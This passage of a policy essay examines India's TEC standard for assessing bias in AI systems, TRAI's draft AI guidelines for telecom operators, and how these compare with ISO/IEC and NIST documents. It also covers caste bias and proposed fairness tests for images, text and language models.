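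TEC has also started on a second standard, for the robustness of AI systems in telecom networks and digital infrastructure. A robust system keeps working properly when its inputs are faulty or an attacker has tampered with them. TEC invited comments until 15 December 2024, and Agarwal and Nene wrote in September 2025 that the standard was still in development, along similar lines to the fairness standard. Robustness may be easier to certify than fairness, since people seldom disagree about whether a network should keep working when its inputs are corrupted.

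The fairness standard covers only tabular data, which leaves out the chatbots and language models that many people now use. Agarwal and colleagues have proposed extending it to images, text and large language models. For images, one method is to record visible attributes such as age and gender in a table, so that an assessor can apply ordinary statistical tests. For text, an assessor can swap the gendered words in a set of test sentences and check whether the model performs equally well on both versions. These techniques come from earlier research, and Agarwal and colleagues don't test them on a system or explain how the results would enter the Fairness Score.

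There is no known case of anyone using the standard to certify a product, and no known tender or regulator's rule that requires certification. Companies may have used it for internal self-assessments, which would leave no public trace. But Prakash and colleagues wrote in January 2026, two and a half years after the standard's release, that practical tools for applying it "remain largely absent". They were introducing their own tool, which gave them some reason to stress the gap, but one of them was Agarwal, who was well placed to know of any exceptions.

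### The telecom regulator's draft guidelines

TRAI is the body most likely to change this, because it regulates the companies that run the networks. TRAI (2023) released its recommendations on AI and big data in telecoms on 20 July, thirteen days after TEC released the standard. The recommendations responded to a 2019 request from the Department of Telecommunications and proposed an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, to oversee responsible AI and regulate its uses. TRAI's chairman later said the government was reviewing them.

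On 30 October 2026, TRAI published draft guidelines for telecom operators, meant to apply the national India AI Governance Guidelines to their sector. It took comments until 27 November, according to Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) describes the main duties. With its board's approval, each operator would set up an AI Governance and Safety Committee, headed by a senior executive, to review its AI systems at least once every financial year. The operator would class every system as high, medium or low risk. Before using any system, it would have to check that the system works correctly, gives fair results and is reliable. Employees would then monitor the system and step in when it made a wrong decision. Operators would also have to report serious incidents,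 but TRAI has not yet specified the deadlines, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*.

The TEC standard would most obviously apply to the duty to check for fair results. Press reports describe that duty without naming a method for meeting it, so it is unclear whether the draft refers to the standard. If TRAI adopts the standard, it will need to take care with the two sets of risk classes, because its own depend on how much a system matters to the network and to consumers, while TEC's reflect the risk of bias. Kumar gives the example of a system that manages network traffic, which TRAI could class as high-risk because a mistake might cut off service in an area. A chatbot for routine questions might fall into a lower class, even if it understood some callers' language much better than others'. The standard's methods wouldn't cover the chatbot anyway,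 but they would suit the postpaid model and probably many fraud detection models, which also tend to use tables of customer records.

The duties that Kumar describes are closer to BSA's position on who should assess than to Agarwal's, since the operator's own committee and staff would do the checking. But TRAI gives BSA less than it wanted on the division of duties, because operators would be responsible for the outcomes of every AI system they use, including those they buy. An operator with that responsibility can't accept a vendor's refusal to explain its model as easily as the one in the postpaid example did. It would have good reason to ask for an independent fairness report before signing the contract, and the TEC standard already has a template for one.

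## A national standard beside ISO/IEC and NIST work

An Indian operator that wants to check a model for bias doesn't have to use the TEC standard. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), which write AI standards through a joint committee, have published two documents on the subject, and the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two more. Indian developers who sell abroad will probably encounter at least one of these four documents, so it matters whether the TEC standard adds to them or conflicts with them.

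### Four other documents

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), numbered TR 24027, is a survey that traces unwanted bias to people's habits of thought, data and engineering decisions, and describes common ways to measure it. Most of these measures also appear in the Fairness Score under other names. Demographic parity is statistical parity, equality of opportunity is the idea behind the equal opportunity difference, and predictive equality compares false positive rates, as the equal mis-opportunity difference does. Agarwal and his co-authors' contribution was to average the measures. TR 24027 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that anyone could pass or fail.

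ISO/IEC's TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), does have requirements. Before evaluating a system, a company must decide how accurate it has to be. The company must also justify that decision in writing and make its criteria testable. Limits on outputs must be numerical, such as a maximum false positive rate, but the company chooses them. If the system is more accurate for some groups than for others, the company must tell the people concerned and explain the difference. The mobile operator would therefore have to explain why its postpaid model recognises reliable men slightly more often than reliable women, even though the gap is within the operator's own limit.

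TS 12791 also deals with a problem that BSA found in TEC's draft, the division of duties between developers and deployers. An AI producer must tell its customers about anything in the system that can affect bias, within the limits of the law. If it withholds information, it must disclose how much and justify doing so, so the vendor of the postpaid model could still keep its method secret but would have to explain why in writing.

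An auditor could check a company against these requirements, but companies usually get certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a separate standard that covers AI management. Agarwal wanted a certificate to show that a particular model treats women fairly, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows only that a company has an orderly way of managing its AI.

NIST's documents are more general. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, sorts an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. On fairness, it calls for organisations to evaluate bias and document the results, but lets them choose the metric and the level of risk they will tolerate. Special Publication 1270, from March 2022, divides bias into three kinds: systemic, human, and statistical and computational. It argues that developers focus too much on the last kind and too little on the institutions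 and people around a system. By that argument, the Fairness Score measures the kind of bias that already gets the most attention, although TEC's questionnaire covers some of the rest.

| Document | What it asks for | Score or threshold | Certification | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEC 57050:2023 | Risk questionnaire, chosen metrics, bias tests, report | Two composite scores; the assessor sets thresholds | Includes a process and template; no known certificates | Voluntary; no known revision |
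| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Nothing; describes sources and measures of bias | Metrics, no pass mark | None | Current; Indian standard by May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Documented steps to treat bias throughout a system's life | The company sets testable limits | Auditable in principle; certificates come under ISO/IEC 42001 | First edition, 2024; Indian standard by May 2026 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Evaluating and managing risks, including bias | None | None | Voluntary; version 1.0 dates from 2023 |
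| NIST SP 1270 | Attention to systemic and human as well as statistical bias | None | None | Guidance from 2022 |

### What is Indian about it

Agarwal and colleagues defend the TEC standard as a detailed tool for developers, in contrast to NIST's high-level framework. The contrast is accurate, but TS 12791 is also detailed, and it goes further on procurement and data sources than anything in the published accounts of the TEC standard. The TEC standard has a narrower advantage over TS 12791, which is that it gives the assessor a set order of work, a risk category, a common formula and a report to fill in.

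TEC's procedure measures bias, while TS 12791 mainly covers how to address it, including how to adjust the training data and how to handle a model trained by someone else. An operator whose model failed a TEC test could then use TS 12791 to reduce the bias.

Prakash and colleagues make a different case for a national standard. They write that caste, region and economic background can act as proxies for bias in Indian data, and that the TEC standard is designed for India's "regulatory and demographic realities". They are surely right about the data, because a model that isn't given an applicant's caste may still infer it from a surname or a village. Foreign toolkits don't include lists of Indian surnames.

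It is much less clear whether the standard does anything about this. Agarwal and colleagues name race, gender and age when they describe its bias tests. Their list of the ways language models discriminate adds nationality, occupation and religion, but not caste. Under Agarwal's 2022 procedure, the assessor draws up the list of protected attributes, and the later accounts don't describe a list that TEC supplies. The standard therefore seems to let an assessor include caste without requiring it. Nishpaksh has features for Indian attributes and for finding proxies, but its test used American defendants sorted into Caucasian and non-Caucasian. None of the seven cases in the 2022 paper used caste either.

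The method would also have difficulty with caste, because its formulas compare one privileged group with one unprivileged group, while Indian official categories include Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes as well as everyone else. Suppose a lender approves 70 per cent of general-category applicants, 68 per cent of applicants from Other Backward Classes and 50 per cent from Scheduled Castes, and that twice as many applicants come from Other Backward Classes as from Scheduled Castes. An assessor who pools the two disadvantaged groups gets an approval rate of 62 per cent, which is 8 points below the general category and inside a 10 per cent band. Comparing each group separately would reveal the 20-point gap for Scheduled Castes, but somebody has to require assessors to do so.

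Economic background raises a different difficulty because income helps predict whether a customer will pay a phone bill. An operator can't treat every gap between rich and poor applicants as bias, so it needs a rule for deciding how much of the gap is legitimate.

These are good reasons to have an Indian standard, and they suggest that it should include a default list of attributes, a method for more than two groups, and advice on obtaining caste records lawfully. Judging by the published descriptions, the TEC standard is weakest on the issues that most justify a national standard. ISO/IEC's 2024 specification, which wasn't written for India, requires companies to consider at-risk groups even when the data don't identify their members. It also calls for companies to check, where appropriate, how well the data cover combinations of groups, such as rural women. Both provisions would help an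 assessor looking for caste bias.

Another argument for keeping some national capacity is that American politics can affect NIST's guidance. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. A country that relied on NIST for its approach to fairness would have to accept such changes or write its own text at short notice.

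### The argument for alignment

BSA warned TEC in January 2023 that domestic standards "too far ahead of international standards development" could diverge from emerging practice. It said this would deter AI development in India and hinder responsible use, while alignment would let Indian companies draw on the best resources available elsewhere. BSA's members sell the same software in many countries and would save money by having to meet only one standard, but so would a small Indian exporter.

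TEC went ahead and released its standard almost sixteen months before TS 12791 came out. Waiting wouldn't have given it the common score it wanted, since TS 12791 doesn't have one. In discussing data sources, ISO/IEC remark that "quantitative assessment of unwanted bias is not usually tractable" and recommend using documentation to decide where measurement is worthwhile. This differs substantially from TEC's idea of rating every system on one scale.

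BSA gave a minor example of misalignment. It thought the draft's definition of machine learning was too brief and pointed to two ISO/IEC texts that could improve it. A better example has since appeared in TS 12791, which requires test data to represent the people the system will serve, whereas Agarwal's 2022 procedure calls for balanced test data when a developer withholds its training data. If four-fifths of postpaid applicants are men, one set of records can't be both representative and balanced by sex. The certifier could collect extra records from women and then weight the results, so the conflict is more an inconvenience than a barrier, but a small firm might have to pay to resolve several like it.

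I doubt any of this has deterred much development. The standard is voluntary and has no known certificates, so not many companies can have lost a sale because of it. BSA's warning would be more convincing if a regulator made the TEC procedure compulsory while customers abroad asked for evidence under the ISO/IEC documents.

Another part of the Indian government has been providing the alignment that BSA asked for. The Bureau of Indian Standards, the national standards body, proposed adopting TR 24027 in a notice dated 15 February 2022, *Draft Indian Standard in Wide Circulation*. TEC sent its own first letter on fairness a week later. The Bureau had prepared an Indian edition by September 2024, but it circulated the document again in September 2025, with comments due by 30 November. It circulated a draft adopting TS 12791 at the same time.

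Both are now Indian standards. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Program of Work* (2026), dated 25 May, includes them among 32 published standards on AI and big data. It also still lists them as awaiting printing, along with several texts that came out years ago. All 32 published standards are ISO/IEC texts, and the TEC standard isn't among them.

Other countries have also adopted ISO/IEC's 2021 report. A catalogue entry lists identical editions in Australia, Denmark and Brazil, and the Singapore Standards eShop sells a Singaporean edition dated 2026. This kind of adoption aligns a country with the international standard but adds nothing local. The Indian drafts mention three changes, none of which concerns caste: reading "Indian Standard" for "International Standard", using a point instead of a comma in decimals, and substituting Indian editions of the other standards cited.

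The same programme includes ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. BSA's complaint that AI auditors had no baseline criteria is therefore partly out of date, although the new criteria apply to audits of how a company manages AI, not to tests of a model for bias. The telecom regulator can now choose between Indian standards from two bodies if it wants a method for its proposed check on fair results. An explanation of how the standards fit together would help.

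The TEC standard could also influence international ones. Mathew reports in *India leading in drafting global standards for responsible, trustworthy AI* that Niraj Verma, a senior official in the Department of Telecommunications, cited it as evidence that India is leading the drafting of global standards. Because the TEC standard is national, the best support for Verma's claim is that the International Telecommunication Union's text on voice chatbots includes the two composite scores. That text was still a draft when Agarwal and Nene described it in September 2025, and there is no known approved version. Approval would weaken BSA's objection considerably, because the score would then be part of international practice. It would also raise the practical question of how to define a false positive for a voice chatbot. Statistical parity is easier, because a tester can calculate it by counting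 how often the chatbot understands callers with different accents.

### Beyond tables

The chatbot draft goes beyond the scope of the TEC standard, which covers tabular data and supervised models, meaning models that learn from examples with known answers. In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues proposed methods for images, text and large language models that would widen that scope, but the methods differ a good deal in what they measure.

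One way to check an image dataset is to train a model on it and test the model on pictures from other datasets. Suppose an operator checks customers' faces before activating a SIM card, using a model trained on well-lit portraits from city shops. If the model does much worse on photographs from village shops, it has probably learned something about the lighting or the cameras. A related test trains a classifier to predict which dataset a picture came from. If it succeeds, the datasets have recognisable quirks. Both tests can reveal a narrow dataset, but they don't measure a gap between groups of people unless the assessor also knows who is in the pictures.

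**Text.** The Word Embedding Association Test examines the lists of numbers, or vectors, by which a language system represents words. Words used in similar ways have vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how close they are. For a word w, the assessor calculates:

s(w) = average cosine with male words − average cosine with female words

A positive value for "engineer" means that the word lies closer to "he" than to "she". The assessor then compares a set of technical occupations with a set of caring ones:

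Effect size = (mean s of the first set − mean s of the second set) / standard deviation of s over both sets

Zero means no difference in association, and the extremes are −2 and 2.

To assess a language model, the assessor can compare two sentences that differ only in the group they mention and see which one the model gives a higher probability. One version of this test hides each word in turn, has the model predict it from the others, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. This suits models trained to fill in blanks. Most chatbots predict the next word instead, so an assessor would need the ordinary probability of the whole sentence. The assessor can also have the model write something and look for patterns in the results. Agarwal and colleagues mention research in which ChatGPT wrote letters of recommendation that linked leadership more strongly with men.

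The proposal tests none of these methods and doesn't link them to the Fairness Score. The missing link matters because the word association test doesn't measure outcomes, and its scale is unrelated to that of an approval rate. If an assessor added the test to four ordinary metrics that were all perfect and got an effect size of 0.5, conventionally considered medium, the Bias Index would be √(0.25 / 5), or 0.22. The Fairness Score would be 0.78, well below the 2022 mark of 0.9, even though the model might never have treated anybody differently.

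The letters come closer to fitting the formula. An assessor could submit the same CV under men's and women's names and count how many letters mention leadership. If 60 per cent of the men's letters do and 45 per cent of the women's, the statistical parity difference is −0.15. But since the CVs are identical, all the candidates are equally deserving, so the equal opportunity difference would only measure the same gap again.

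Access is another problem, because the word association test requires the model's internal vectors and the sentence test requires its probabilities. A company that sells a chatbot may reveal neither, so an outside auditor would often be limited to examining only the text the model produces.

The examples in the proposal are also in English. Swapping "he" for "she" is easy in English, but Hindi usually uses the same pronoun for both, and the verb often shows the gender, so a Hindi test set would need different rules. A test for caste might swap surnames. Tests like these would be a good Indian contribution to the field, and India could develop them without waiting for ISO/IEC.

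TEC doesn't seem to have acted on the proposal yet. When Prakash and colleagues presented Nishpaksh in January 2026, they were still working from the 2023 standard and described image and text tests as planned extensions.

The ISO/IEC documents don't fill the gap. TR 24027 came out a year before ChatGPT, and its main measures are calculated from a table of right and wrong predictions, which is hard to build from free-form answers. TS 12791 covers only classification (sorting cases into categories) and regression (predicting numbers), though it isn't limited to tabular data and includes speech recognition as an example.

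NIST has gone furthest, with its Generative AI Profile of July 2024, a companion to its risk framework. The profile lists harmful bias among the risks of generative models and suggests benchmarks and tests with altered prompts. It sets no pass mark, so a company that ran every suggested test would still have to decide whether the results were good enough.
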